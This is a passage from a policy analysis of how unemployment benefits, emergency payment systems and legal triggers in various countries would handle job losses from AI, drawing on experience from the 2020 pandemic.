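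The 73 and 44 percent figures measure different events, so the difference between them does not show how much emergency programmes added. The pandemic simulation includes new government measures, and most of the people it covers kept their employment contracts and lost pay for weeks or months, so few of them used up a benefit. In a stress test, people become unemployed and rely on the rules that normally apply. A later study, which Coady and colleagues cite, attributes 37 percentage points of the absorption in 2020 to automatic stabilisers and another 37.4 to new measures. Without the new measures, the share of lost income absorbed in 2020 would have been similar to that in an ordinary stress test.

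Even within 2020, the national figures are hard to compare. Denmark replaced the largest share of lost market income, 93 percent, and the Netherlands the smallest, 46 percent. But the Dutch government paid its subsidy to employers, who kept paying wages, so those workers lost hardly any market income in the model. Dutch market income fell by only 1 percent, and the 46 percent figure covers only that small loss. Ireland's market income, by contrast, fell by 20 percent and its disposable income by 6.4 percent, the largest falls in the EU.

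The Danish result came mainly from paying the wages of people who would soon return to work, so a government facing permanent job losses could hardly repeat it.

### Current rates and recent reforms

The table gives the main rules for an employee who loses a job in late 2026. Germany calculates its benefit from net pay and most of the other countries from gross pay, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

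| Country | Benefit at the start | Longest duration | Changes in 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 90 percent of pay, up to a fairly low cap | 2 years | Fewer job-centre requirements; three standard levels of minimum income benefit |
| Sweden | 80 percent, up to 27,200 kronor a month | 300 benefit days, almost 14 months | Eligibility now depends on income; the rate falls sooner |
| Germany | 60 percent, or 67 with a child | 12 months, up to 24 for older workers | None to the rate or duration |
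| Belgium | 65 percent, up to a cap | 2 years, depending on career | Previously no time limit |
| Spain | 70 percent, up to a cap | 2 years | Higher and wider assistance after insurance ends |
| Italy | 75 percent of lower pay, with a cap | 2 years | Stricter for people who recently quit another job |
| Slovakia | 50 percent | 6 months | The rate now falls from the fourth month |
| United Kingdom | Flat, about £95 a week | 6 months | None to the rate structure or duration |
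| United States | About half of pay, up to state caps | 26 weeks in most states | No national change |

These starting rates are a poor guide to how much income insurance replaces over a long spell out of work. In a full year without work, it would replace 40 percent of the Bremen clerk's gross salary. The office administrator on $5,000 a month would get about 49 percent in Sweden, despite the cap, and 6 percent in Alabama. A Slovak worker would get 20 percent.

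The Slovak worker would have received 25 percent before the government's recent savings package. According to the OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*, the benefit used to stay at 50 percent of earlier pay for all six months. It now falls to 40 percent in the fourth month, 30 in the fifth and 20 in the sixth.

Belgium has made the more fundamental change. Unlike most countries, it used to pay unemployment benefits without a time limit, which is about the best protection insurance can offer against a job loss that turns out to be permanent. Benefits now end after two years at most and fall faster before then. The stress test that ranked Belgium first used the 2025 rules. Belgium's high taxes would still give it a good coefficient, but someone whose occupation had disappeared would be much less secure than that ranking implies.

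Other governments have also been cutting unemployment benefits or tightening the rules for them. Iceland reported plans to shorten the maximum benefit period from 30 months to 18. Austria is ending most people's right to keep a small job while they draw benefits, and New Zealand makes people on its jobseeker benefit reapply every 26 weeks instead of every 52. The OECD collected these measures in a survey about saving money, so it heard mostly about cuts. Spain and Ireland made benefits more generous, Ireland by linking them to earnings.

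The OECD cites a review of 57 studies which found that more generous benefits keep people out of work only moderately longer. Governments with deficits and fairly low unemployment can use this finding to defend shorter benefits. But those shorter benefits would still be the rule in the first months of an AI shock, when new jobs might be much harder to find.

For people with short work histories, qualifying conditions matter as much as benefit rates. Unédic's *Europ info 2022* (2022), a comparison by the body that runs French unemployment insurance, notes that Italy required only three months of work in the previous four years, far less than Germany did. Italy's benefit lasts for half the time worked, so a young Italian who had worked only three months would qualify but be paid for only about six weeks.

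Replacement rates for couples also count the partner's wage. If two Australian partners both earn the average wage and one loses their job, the couple keeps 50 percent of its income, even though it receives nothing from Australia's means-tested benefit. These figures come from OECD data reproduced in DBnomics' *Net replacement rates in unemployment*.

### A simulated AI shock in Ireland

*Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) assigns job losses according to how exposed each occupation is to AI, whereas most stress tests spread them evenly or copy an earlier recession. In the central scenario, 7 percent of jobs disappear. Keyboard clerks lose 18 percent of their jobs and computing professionals about 14 percent, while doctors and nurses lose none. People who keep their jobs get an average pay rise of 2.6 percent, and returns on savings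 and investments rise slightly.

About 5 percent of people in the richest fifth of the population become unemployed, compared with less than 1 percent in the poorest fifth. Taxes and benefits offset almost all of the average income loss in the poorest fifth. In the richest fifth they offset around half, mostly through lower taxes.

The researchers treated everyone who lost a job as having been unemployed for more than nine months, by which time Irish unemployment insurance has stopped. Their results therefore describe the support that remains afterwards, which makes them unusually relevant to permanent job losses. The results would be better in the first months, when insurance is still paid. They are also averages across all households, most of which lose no job and get a pay rise in this scenario. A dismissed computing professional whose partner works would do far worse than the average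 for the top income group.

Doorley and colleagues also varied the size of the shock. If 10 percent of jobs disappeared and nobody's pay rose, the government's revenue from income tax and social insurance, after welfare payments, would fall by nearly a quarter. If nobody lost a job and pay rose by 5 percent, that revenue would grow by 14 percent. They assume that no displaced worker finds another job, so their simulation probably overstates the losses in an economy that is still hiring.

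### What the simulations leave out

EUROMOD normally assumes that everyone entitled to a benefit claims it, but take-up of means-tested benefits is usually incomplete, according to *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance*. If a quarter of the benefit money in the EU stress test went unclaimed, benefits would replace about €10 of every €100 lost instead of €13. The coefficient would fall only from 44 to 41 percent, but the people who didn't claim would get no benefit at all.

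The simulations also leave out people who were never hired. A graduate who can't find a first job has no market income to lose, so she doesn't enter the calculation. A severe hiring freeze could therefore leave a country's coefficient unchanged.

The models also leave out the effects of lost spending on other people's jobs. Coady and colleagues estimate that households would cut their consumption by only about €15 for every €100 of market income lost, because many would draw on savings or borrow. But this assumes that the loss is temporary. The longer it lasted, the more households would have to cut, and the more customers shops and restaurants would lose.

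Testing the insurance systems as well as the household budgets could fill some of these gaps. *Stress Testing Unemployment Insurance and Labor Market Programs* (Hari, Laporsek and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for countries in Europe and Central Asia, designed mainly for climate change but also covering technological change.

The models also leave out how long a claim takes to process. An American who waited until June 2020 for the full benefits due in April would have the same coefficient for the year as someone whose state paid on time.

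## How quickly governments have paid out emergency support

In the spring of 2020 nearly every government tried to replace lost wages at the same time, so that spring is the best measured test of how long people wait for help. Togo paid its first recipients the day after it announced a programme. Nigeria announced cash payments for city residents in the same month and started paying the following January, according to Bastagli and Lowe's *Social protection response to Covid-19 and beyond* (2021). National wealth explains only some of these differences. Governments paid quickly mainly when they already had usable records of the people they wanted to pay and a way to send them money.

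### Eight countries compared

All dates in the table are from 2020. In Britain, Germany, Denmark and Australia the state paid employers, who went on paying their staff.

| Scheme | Announced | Legal authority | Opened | First payment | Reach in roughly the first month | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stimulus payments | March 17 | Act of March 27 | No application for most people | About April 11 | About 130 million people | Tax returns |
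| US unemployment supplement | March 25 | Act of March 27 | No separate application | About April 21 on average | No reliable count | State wage records |
| Canada's emergency benefit | March 18 | Act of March 25 | April 6 | Within days | Over 7 million applicants | Social insurance numbers and applicants' declarations |
| UK furlough | March 20 | Treasury direction of April 15 | April 20 | Late April, to employers | About 8 million jobs | Payroll reports to the tax authority |
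| German short-time work | March 8 (easier rules) | Permanent law, loosened on March 13 | Already open | Usual payday, with employers repaid later | About 6 million workers in April | Firms' payrolls |
| Danish wage compensation | March 14 | Ministerial order | March 25 | Usual payday, with employers repaid later | Roughly 200,000 employees | Firms' payrolls |
| Australia's JobKeeper | March 30 | Act of April 9 | April 20 | Early May, to employers | About 3.5 million workers | Digital payroll reports |
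| Brazil's emergency aid | March 18 | Act of April 2 | April 7 | April 9 | About 50 million people | Welfare register, tax numbers and a phone app |
| Togo's Novissi | April 8 | Government programme during a state of emergency | April 8 | April 9 | About 35 percent of urban adults, April to June | Voter register |

Germany had the least to set up because firms could already apply for short-time work, and the new law only had to loosen the conditions. Workers could go from their last full wage to their first reduced one without a gap, as long as their employer could advance the money.

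Britain had no existing furlough scheme, but it opened one 31 days after announcing it. It could do so because the tax authority already had employers' payroll reports. Relying on these reports also left some people out. The authority would pay only for staff whom an employer had reported by a cut-off date, at first February 28 and later March 19. Someone who had changed jobs, but whose new employer had not reported them by then, needed their old employer to take them back.

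Self-employed people in Britain waited longer, because the tax authority had only their annual returns. Their scheme opened on May 13 and began paying later that month. A translator who had started freelancing after April 2019 had no qualifying return on file and got nothing from the scheme until 2021.

In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service started sending stimulus payments after about two weeks, using tax records it already held. Unemployment benefits under the same law went through more than fifty separate offices and took longer to arrive.

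### American unemployment offices

For its audit *COVID-19* (2021), the U.S. Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General asked each state how many days it took to make its first payment under each of three new programmes after the CARES Act took effect on March 27, 2020. States took an average of 25 days for the $600 weekly supplement, 38 days for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered freelancers and others outside regular unemployment insurance, and 50 days for the extra 13 weeks of benefits for people who had exhausted theirs.

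New Hampshire was the fastest to pay its first Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claim, after 3 days. Wisconsin took 56 days, and the Northern Mariana Islands, a Pacific territory, was the slowest at 111. Alabama, one of the quicker states, took 13 days to start paying the supplement and 27 to start paying extended benefits. The supplement more than tripled Alabama's maximum benefit of $275 a week. Iowa, where regular benefits are much more generous, took 19 days to start paying the supplement and 61 to start paying extended benefits.

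These figures mark the first payment to anybody, so most people waited longer than they suggest. For regular unemployment insurance, the Department of Labor expects states to pay 87 percent of new claimants within 21 days, or within 14 days in states that don't pay for the first week. The auditors applied the 21-day standard to 12 states they considered high-risk. Nine missed the standard for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and the other three could not supply usable data. Only Illinois was shown to have met it for the supplement.

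Ohio took more than 70 days to process nearly half of its first payments, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Key Insights*. The office administrator on $5,000 a month would have lost about $11,500 in wages by then. States did make back payments, but one claimant in a news story that the auditors cite had lost his home and car by the time his money arrived.

### Why the money was late

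Payments were slow partly because there were too many claims. Americans filed more than 57 million initial unemployment claims between late March and the beginning of August 2020, compared with 11 million in all of 2019. Kansas received 12.5 million phone calls in April, more than four for every resident.

The offices also had too few people who could handle claims. Federal money for running the offices depends partly on the number of claims, so it fell by 21 percent between 2010 and 2019 as unemployment declined, according to GAO. Arizona normally took six to eight weeks to train someone to decide disputed claims. Florida nearly doubled its staff, but its claims over three months were about 27 times the number in the same months of 2019. Minnesota calculated that the usual federal staffing formula would have given it about 4,000 employees, which its officials considered impractical.

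This funding rule is a problem for anyone who would rely on unemployment insurance in an AI shock. New claims are now very low, so the offices are presumably getting less money for staff while some people want them to prepare.

Old software is often blamed for the delays, but it seems to explain only some of them. Many states still used systems from the 1970s. On average, states that had finished modernising started extended benefits 15 days sooner than states that were still planning to, and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance 8 days sooner, but they were no faster with the supplement. Some states also departed from this pattern. Kentucky was still planning its modernisation and paid its first Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claim after 6 days. Maine took 94 days to start extended benefits even though it had finished modernising. Florida had finished too, and some of its callers waited eight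 hours or more.

Whether a state had run a similar program before mattered at least as much. Congress had created a weekly supplement and extended benefits during the Great Recession, and four of the six states that GAO studied could reuse some of their existing software for the new versions. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had no such predecessor. Arizona and Massachusetts decided that their existing systems couldn't support it and set up separate ones.

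Surprisingly, extended benefits took the longest. The most likely reason is that few people had exhausted their regular benefits by April, so states could leave that programme until last. Many more people would need it after a permanent loss of jobs.

The rules also delayed payments. The Department of Labor sent out instructions for the supplement on April 4, for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance on April 5 and for extended benefits on April 10, and later revised some of them. States also had to establish that an applicant did not qualify for regular insurance before approving Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. A freelance translator who had once held a part-time job might therefore have had to apply for regular insurance, wait for a refusal and then apply for the pandemic program.

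GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* reports that most states were paying these workers by the end of May, though some people went months without income. In North Dakota and Wisconsin, it found that Black applicants were about half as likely as white applicants to receive the benefit, while Louisiana and New York had no such gap. GAO could not determine the cause, which might be how states reviewed claims or which identities fraudsters used.

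The Department of Labor defended the states by pointing out that even a swift introduction of a new benefit normally takes at least 30 months. The states' 38 days was remarkably fast by that standard, but still longer than the month between rent payments.

### Canada's way around its insurance system

Canada faced a similar surge in claims and chose to bypass its usual process. In one week in March 2020, about 500,000 people applied for Employment Insurance, compared with 27,000 in the same week a year earlier. Each claim normally required a record from the employer, a count of hours worked and a calculation based on past earnings. The software that supported this process was about half a century old. Millions of workers would not have qualified for Employment Insurance anyway.

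The government first planned to add support for people the insurance did not cover. According to the Auditor General of Canada, the government announced two new benefits on March 18, one of them for people who could not work because of illness or caring duties and had no paid sick leave or sickness benefits from the insurance. A week later, Parliament replaced this plan with a single flat payment.

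The insurance office still took part. According to the House of Commons of Canada, people who qualified for Employment Insurance applied under one stream and others under a second, and both paid C$500 a week. Well-paid workers lost a little, because the insurance could have paid them up to C$573, but they had their money within days.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *The Canada Emergency Response Benefit prioritized speedy payments* (2021) praised the departments for working quickly with little time for analysis. It criticized the tax agency for not introducing a control on suspicious applications at the launch, although the agency already had enough information to do so and it would have taken almost no time.

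The tax agency took a similar risk with the wage subsidy for employers when it chose not to ask for employees' social insurance numbers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Emergency Wage Subsidy; Canada Emergency Response Benefit* (2021) points out that these numbers could have helped the agency spot people who were claiming for themselves while their employer claimed for them. Old software and incomplete tax records ruled out some other checks.

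### What made poorer countries fast

Togo had no register of poor households in 2020 and no time to build one, so it used its voter register instead. The voter register was nearly universal, was up to date because of a recent election, and recorded where people lived and what work they did. According to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, people registered by mobile phone, and those who qualified received roughly $10 every two weeks as mobile money, without having to visit an office or own a bank account.

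Brazil was nearly as quick on a far larger scale. It paid people on its welfare register first and let others apply through an app. A state bank opened 14 million new accounts by smartphone. The programme eventually reached about a third of the population.

*Drivers of Timely and Large-Scale Cash Responses to COVID-19*, by the social protection advisory service SPACE, compares first payment dates in 53 low- and middle-income countries. It looks for correlations between how quickly a country paid and its circumstances, its laws and funding, the capacity of its social protection system and the way it delivered payments.

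*Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (Gentilini 2022), written for the World Bank, reports that 98 programmes extending cash to new people took an average of 26 days from announcement to first payment, with a range of 2 to 119. Raising the amount for people who already received a benefit took 18 days on average. Programmes that found people through an existing social register took 11 days, while those that enrolled everybody afresh took 36.

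These averages are based on very few cases, since only five programmes in that comparison used a social register, but examples from individual countries support them. In Ghana, people already on the main cash programme got a top-up in May 2020, while daily wage earners in the capital waited until November for a new benefit. In Chile, the government could pay more than 2 million people directly into basic bank accounts linked to their national identity numbers, according to CGAP's *Social Assistance Payments in Response to COVID-19*.

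SPACE also warned that a first payment date is an imperfect measure, because many people, often the poorest, are paid much later. Peru, for example, announced a nearly universal payment in early May and was paying households on its social register that same month. Households that still had to register weren't paid until August, three months after the announcement and after the strict lockdown had ended in June.

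Rapid enrolment could also leave out some groups. Pakistan enrolled 7.3 million new recipients in the first week of its emergency programme, but women were underrepresented, according to *The use of cash assistance in the Covid‐19 humanitarian response*.

Social registers may also miss workers who lose their jobs to AI, because they cover only about a fifth of the population on average and governments built most of them to find the poor. An accountant in Lima or a call-centre agent in Manila may be on the tax rolls and have a bank account but not appear in any welfare database. To pay such people quickly, a country would have to connect its tax, payroll and banking records in advance.

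Rich countries had some of the same problems. Japan decided to pay all its nearly 125 million residents and left the work to local governments, whose staff had to answer inquiries and check mailed forms. Most of the money went out in late June and early July, although a few places had started in May. Gentilini cites a study of large Japanese cities in which postal applications were faster than online ones because the cities had not prepared properly for online applications.

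### Speed, error and fraud

A government that pays first and checks later will pay some people it shouldn't. The American unemployment programmes are the worst well-documented case. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance at first let applicants certify their own eligibility, without proof of income or identity. Arizona paid $1.6 billion to people using stolen identities. California estimated that it had sent $800 million to 45,000 prisoners, or nearly $18,000 each. Someone used one social security number in 29 states to collect more than $220,000.

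In 2021 the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated that at least $39.2 billion in improper payments might escape detection. This cautious estimate applied the programme's usual error rate of about 10 percent to the $392 billion states had drawn by then. GAO later estimated fraud alone at $100 billion to $135 billion over the whole pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid.

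The states' own figures on overpayments were almost useless. They reported a rate of 0.4 percent in the new programmes, compared with 3.6 percent in regular insurance the year before, but error is very unlikely to have fallen by about nine tenths in such a chaotic year. Two fifths of the states had not carried out all the required checks against other databases, such as lists of people who had started new jobs.

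It would be easy to conclude that fast payment means fraud, but the programmes don't line up that way.

| Programme | Time to first payment | Estimated error or fraud |
|---|---|---|
| US stimulus payments | About 2 weeks after the law | Around 2 percent |
| UK furlough | About 5 weeks after the announcement | Roughly 5 percent |
| Universal Credit, 2020–21 | About 5 weeks after a claim, without an advance | 14.5 percent |
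| US Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | 38 days after the law, on average | About 36 percent |

Agencies define these rates differently. American agencies, for instance, also count payments whose paperwork is too poor to show whether they were proper. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 2 and 36 percent. The stimulus payments were the fastest and most accurate of the four because the tax office already knew who the recipients were and asked them to prove very little. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was slow and full of fraud because the states lacked records on the self-employed and had to judge applicants' earnings, past work and reasons for losing it.

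Checking identity is much faster than checking eligibility. A computer can quickly compare a claimant's name and number with a list of prisoners or with claims in other states, and doing so would have stopped some of the worst abuses. A trained person needs much longer to work out whether a translator lost her clients because of the pandemic. A sensible emergency programme would check identity before paying anyone and leave most eligibility checks until later.

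Late crackdowns on suspected fraud also harm people. At the end of 2020, California suspended payments on roughly a million claims that looked suspicious. More than half were genuine, so the state had cut off legitimate claimants whom it had initially paid quickly.

### What has improved since

By May 2022, 31 American states had modernised their benefit systems, their tax systems or both, up from 23 in September 2019. Congress provided $2 billion for improvements in 2021 but took back half of it in 2023. The country still has no permanent way to pay benefits to freelancers. In 2022, GAO recommended that the Department of Labor study ways to support them and advise Congress, but that recommendation was still open in April 2024.

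Canada has been replacing the software that runs its old-age pension, and Employment Insurance is next. If AI caused rapid job losses before that work was finished, officials would probably pay another flat benefit. Australia abandoned a new system for calculating welfare entitlements in 2023, after spending about A$190 million on it.

Elsewhere, governments have filled gaps that became clear in 2020. Since April 2026, self-employed people in Britain with business or rental income above £50,000 have had to send the tax authority quarterly updates, so in another emergency the authority would no longer depend on a tax return that might be more than a year old. Most freelancers earn less than that, but the threshold is due to fall. In November 2020, Brazil's central bank introduced Pix, an instant payment system that most adults now use.

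Germany had no way to send money to every resident in 2020, and in 2022 it still had to pay most workers through their employers to help with energy bills. A law passed in late 2022 allows the federal tax office to store a bank account number next to each person's tax number. Denmark has had a similar system for much longer, and nearly every adult there has an account registered for payments from the state.

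None of these systems has since had to cope with anything like the spring of 2020. Gentilini recommends that governments routinely stress-test their social protection systems. An unemployment office could test its software fairly cheaply by running made-up claims through it at ten times the usual volume and seeing what breaks, but it is harder to rehearse hiring and training a thousand people.

### How an AI shock would differ

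The quick decisions of 2020 are a poor guide to how soon governments would respond to job losses from AI. When governments closed workplaces in the pandemic, they knew that wages would stop the same week, and parliaments that usually take months to pass laws did so in days. Job losses to AI could build up for a year or more before politicians agreed that they were happening.

Governments might deliver ordinary benefits more smoothly than they did in the spring of 2020. If AI removed a tenth of American jobs over two years, offices would receive far fewer new claims a week than they did then, and could manage with some extra staff. But any new benefit, for freelancers or for graduates who can't find a first job, would face the same lack of records that delayed Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

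Claims were quicker to approve during the pandemic because nobody blamed workers for it. States could stop requiring people to look for work because few jobs were available and going out to look for one was dangerous. After a wave of automation, many employers would still be hiring, so states would probably keep the requirement and have to enforce it.

Public sympathy might not last either. Gentilini cites a German study which found that support for unemployment insurance rose early in the pandemic, when anyone might lose their job, but returned to its old level within a year as it became clearer who was at risk. With AI, many people might know from the start that their own jobs are fairly safe.

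People also expected the pandemic to end. Taxpayers will tolerate crude flat payments and frequent errors for a few months, and offices can borrow staff from other departments for about as long. Emergency cash programmes around the world lasted four and a half months on average, and governments extended only about one in six of those with available data. Someone whose occupation had disappeared would still be out of work when the payments stopped.

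## Where the law must change first: delays, lapses and automatic triggers

The German government can double the maximum length of short-time work with a three-paragraph ordinance. To extend an emergency unemployment benefit in the United States, Congress has to pass a law, the president has to sign it, and more than fifty unemployment offices then have to carry it out. Such differences in procedure largely explain why the decision lag, the time a government takes to authorise a response, is a few weeks in some countries and several months in others.

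### Powers that ministers already hold

The German government can extend short-time work without a vote in parliament when labour market conditions are exceptional. The coalition parties agreed on the latest extension on November 27, 2025, and the cabinet adopted it on December 17 (Pappelbaum, 2025, *Kurzarbeitergeld verlängert*). Two days later, the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) published it and the Bundesagentur für Arbeit sent instructions to its local offices (*Weisung 202512020 vom 19.12.2025*, 2025). The extension took effect on January 1, which was 35 days after the coalition's agreement.

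Ministers can move faster than that. They decided on the surprise extension of 2012 within a few days, as Fitzenberger and colleagues recount.

In early March 2020 German ministers had the power to lengthen short-time work but not to make it easier for firms to qualify. On March 13 parliament passed an act that let them lower the share of a firm's staff who had to be affected from a third to a tenth, and refund employers' social contributions. Ministers used both powers on March 25 and backdated the change to March 1, according to *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (2026), a paper by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A firm that had cut hours in the first week of March therefore lost nothing by the delay. On April 16 the labour ministry used an older power to let people who had qualified by the end of 2019 stay on short-time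 work for up to 21 months (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, *Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld*, 2020).

British ministers can change benefit rates by regulation. On March 20, 2020, they announced that Universal Credit would rise by about £20 a week. The *Social Security (Coronavirus) (Further Measures) Regulations 2020* (2020) came into force on March 30. Ministers signed the *Social Security (Coronavirus) (Further Measures) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) on Friday, April 3, and put them before Parliament that afternoon. The amendments took effect the following Monday. Ministers would normally have had to consult the Social Security Advisory Committee first, but the law lets them skip this step when a matter is urgent. The committee discussed the regulations in May, when people were already getting the money (Social Security Advisory Committee, 2020).

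The following spring, new regulations extended the increase for six months (rightsnet, 2021). Ministers then let it end in October 2021. Delegated power lets ministers raise a benefit quickly and withdraw the increase just as easily.

### What an ordinance can't do

Germany's delegated powers are widest for jobs that are expected to return. If the payroll clerk in Bremen is in the eleventh month of her unemployment insurance and nobody is hiring payroll clerks, no minister can give her a thirteenth month by ordinance. In May 2020 parliament had to pass an act to give people whose insurance was running out another three months. The same act raised short-time pay for people who had been on reduced hours for a long time.

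Transfer short-time work, the scheme for staff whose jobs have gone for good, is equally inflexible. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that nobody can extend it beyond twelve months. A government that wanted to prepare for AI could therefore ask parliament now, at little cost, for power over these two time limits as well.

Parliament also limits the powers it grants. In a 2022 bill sent to the Deutscher Bundestag, the government sought to renew its pandemic powers so that it could still act at short notice that autumn. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2022) pointed out that every ordinance would need an end date. Most of the powers would also expire in June 2023 under the bill, although the research service still listed several of them in July 2026.

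The *Verlängerung der Höchstbezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitsentschädigung um sechs Monate* (2025) explains that the Swiss government may renew an extension of short-time work benefits from 12 to 18 months only if official forecasts show no recovery in the labour market over the next year. This test is harder to interpret loosely than Germany's "exceptional" conditions, which ministers judge for themselves. But forecasts would probably also show no recovery after a permanent loss of jobs, when paying people to wait for their old work makes least sense.

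Legislatures can be quick too. Canada's parliament approved its emergency benefit a week after the government announced the first version. When everyone agrees there is an emergency, delegating power to ministers may save only a few days. It saves much more time when parliament is divided or busy, though ministers still have to agree among themselves.

### Agreement among 27 governments

The European Union has no unemployment insurance of its own, so in 2020 it helped member states pay for theirs. On April 2 the European Commission proposed SURE, a programme of cheap loans of up to €100 billion, mainly for short-time work and similar schemes. The member states adopted it on May 19, but SURE could not lend until every member state had signed its share of a €25 billion guarantee, which took until September. Italy, Spain and Poland received the first €17 billion on October 27, nearly seven months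 after the proposal.

Workers did not have to wait that long, because their governments had already paid them and could use the loans to cover past spending. That works only if a government can borrow enough to get through the first months. SURE lent €98.4 billion to 19 countries and closed at the end of 2022. An AI shock would require a new programme, and governments would have to reach agreement again, possibly while disagreeing about whether the job losses were temporary.

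### American benefits that expire

Congress usually gives emergency benefits an end date. If people still need them then, the House, the Senate and the president all have to agree to continue them.

On June 30, 2008, a programme of extra weeks of benefits became law for people who had used up their regular unemployment insurance. Congress later amended or extended it eleven times. In 2010 the programme lapsed repeatedly. At the end of February one senator, Jim Bunning of Kentucky, held up an extension for several days because Congress had not found the money to pay for it. The longest lapse ran from early June to July 22, with unemployment above 9 percent, and cut off about 2.5 million people, whom Congress later paid retroactively. The programme ended for good in December 2013, and 1.3 million people lost their benefits at once, this time without retroactive payment. The Senate voted to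 revive it the following April, but the House never took up the bill.

The same thing happened in 2020, when the $600 weekly supplement ended on July 25. The House had voted in May to continue it into 2021, but many senators objected that it paid people more than their jobs had. On August 8 President Trump ordered a substitute called Lost Wages Assistance, using a law on disaster relief. It offered up to $44 billion for weekly payments of $300, and states could add $100. It covered only six weeks and excluded people whose ordinary benefit was less than $100 a week, many of whom had been badly paid or had worked part-time.

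Trump's order shows that an American president has some delegated power of this kind, but much less than a German minister has. The money came from a disaster fund with a limited balance, and each state had to apply and then set up the payments. When the money ran out, unemployed people went almost four months without any weekly supplement (Dutta Gupta 2021).

### The lapse of December 26, 2020

Two larger programmes were due to end on December 26, one for freelancers and others outside regular insurance and one for people who had used up their regular benefits. Together they had about 11.6 million claims. Congress passed an extension on December 21, but Trump did not sign it until December 27, a day after both programmes had lapsed.

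By then states had told people that their benefits were ending and had begun to close the programmes. They now had six days to restart the programmes under new rules on proving identity and past work. The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays* (2021) tracked the restarts. Minnesota was paying people again by January 4. Colorado, whose system was down for maintenance, announced that people could reopen their claims on February 1. Some officials in Wisconsin did not expect to pay the additional weeks until March.

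The Century Foundation estimated that unemployed people should have received about $46 billion in the first four weeks of January. They received $28.7 billion, according to Treasury data. The foundation put the shortfall at $17.6 billion, or roughly $900 per claim.

This figure needs some care because it assumes that everyone claiming in late December still qualified throughout January, and because about half of the money due was a new $300 supplement that would have taken time to set up even without a lapse. Most people eventually received what they were owed. But someone who got her January benefits in February had to pay January's rent some other way, and the delay followed a vote that Congress could have held in the autumn.

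State governments can also cut benefits short. Congress funded the pandemic programmes until September 2021, but 26 states ended some or all of them earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### When the government shuts down

The federal shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, interrupted support because Congress had not approved the annual budget, not because any benefit had expired. Regular unemployment insurance continued because trust funds pay for it. Food stamps depend on the annual budget, and many of the 42 million people who rely on them received their November benefits late or only in part while courts considered whether the government had to pay.

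The government also didn't carry out its unemployment survey for October 2025, so it never published a rate for that month. A law that expands benefits at a certain unemployment rate should therefore specify what to use when no rate is available, such as the last published figure or the weekly claims that states continue to receive.

### The trigger from 1970

The United States does have a permanent automatic trigger, in Extended Benefits, the programme of additional weeks that Congress created in 1970.

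Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular unemployment insurance as a share of the jobs it covers. To set off the trigger, the rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. The rate leaves out freelancers, graduates looking for a first job, people who never filed a claim and people who have exhausted their regular benefits. If many people lose their jobs for good, the rate can fall simply because their benefits have run out.

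States may also choose a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which includes these groups if they are looking for work. This trigger adds 13 weeks of benefits at 6.5 percent unemployment and 20 weeks at 8 percent, provided that the rate is at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years.

That condition works badly after a structural job loss. Suppose unemployment in a state rises from 4 to 7 percent in 2027 and stays there. In 2028 the trigger is still on, because 7 percent is well above the 2026 rate. In 2029 unemployment is no higher than in either of the previous two years, so Extended Benefits stop. Congress responded to this problem after the financial crisis by temporarily letting states look back three years instead of two. If the job loss is permanent, that only delays the cut-off by a year.

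When the trigger switches off, everyone's payments stop at once, including those of people in their second extra week. The state must then wait at least 13 weeks before restarting them. States normally pay half the cost, so many prefer not to adopt the more sensitive trigger. During the pandemic, 13 states, including California and Texas, adopted it only for as long as the federal government paid the full cost.

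Extended Benefits also depend on each state's ordinary rules. They normally last half as long as regular benefits, up to the 13-week limit. The office administrator in Alabama, who gets 14 weeks of regular benefits, would therefore get seven extra weeks at $275 a week, or $1,925.

### The tiers in the 2025 bill

The commissions of 1980 and 1996 recommended repairs to unemployment insurance. Congress last made a major change to this trigger in 1992. The most detailed recent proposal is the 2025 bill that preceded Wyden's current draft. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025) sets out four tiers based on the three-month average unemployment rate.

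| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks today, in a state with the more sensitive trigger | Extra weeks under the 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 percent | 0 | 13 |
| 6.5 percent | 13 | 26 |
| 7.5 percent | 13 | 39 |
| 8 percent | 20 | 39 |
| 8.5 percent | 20 | 52 |

The bill drops the comparison with earlier years, so benefits would remain extended for as long as unemployment stayed high. It also lets people use up the weeks they have already been granted, instead of cutting them off abruptly, and removes the 13-week wait. The federal government would pay the full cost. The administrator in Alabama would get at least 13 extra weeks instead of seven.

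A second trigger in the bill responds to a rise in unemployment. If the national three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year, every state adds 13 weeks, even if that rate is still only 4.5 percent.

In 2008 these rules would not have extended benefits much earlier than Congress did, since unemployment reached 5.5 percent at about the time of the first emergency extension. They would have helped most in 2010, because Congress would not have had to vote every few months on whether to continue payments.

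### Two million unemployed graduates

An unemployment trigger can miss a large loss of jobs because the American labour force is so big. Suppose it has 170 million people and 4.5 percent of them are unemployed. Another 6.8 million people would have to be unemployed before the rate reached 8.5 percent and the highest tier applied.

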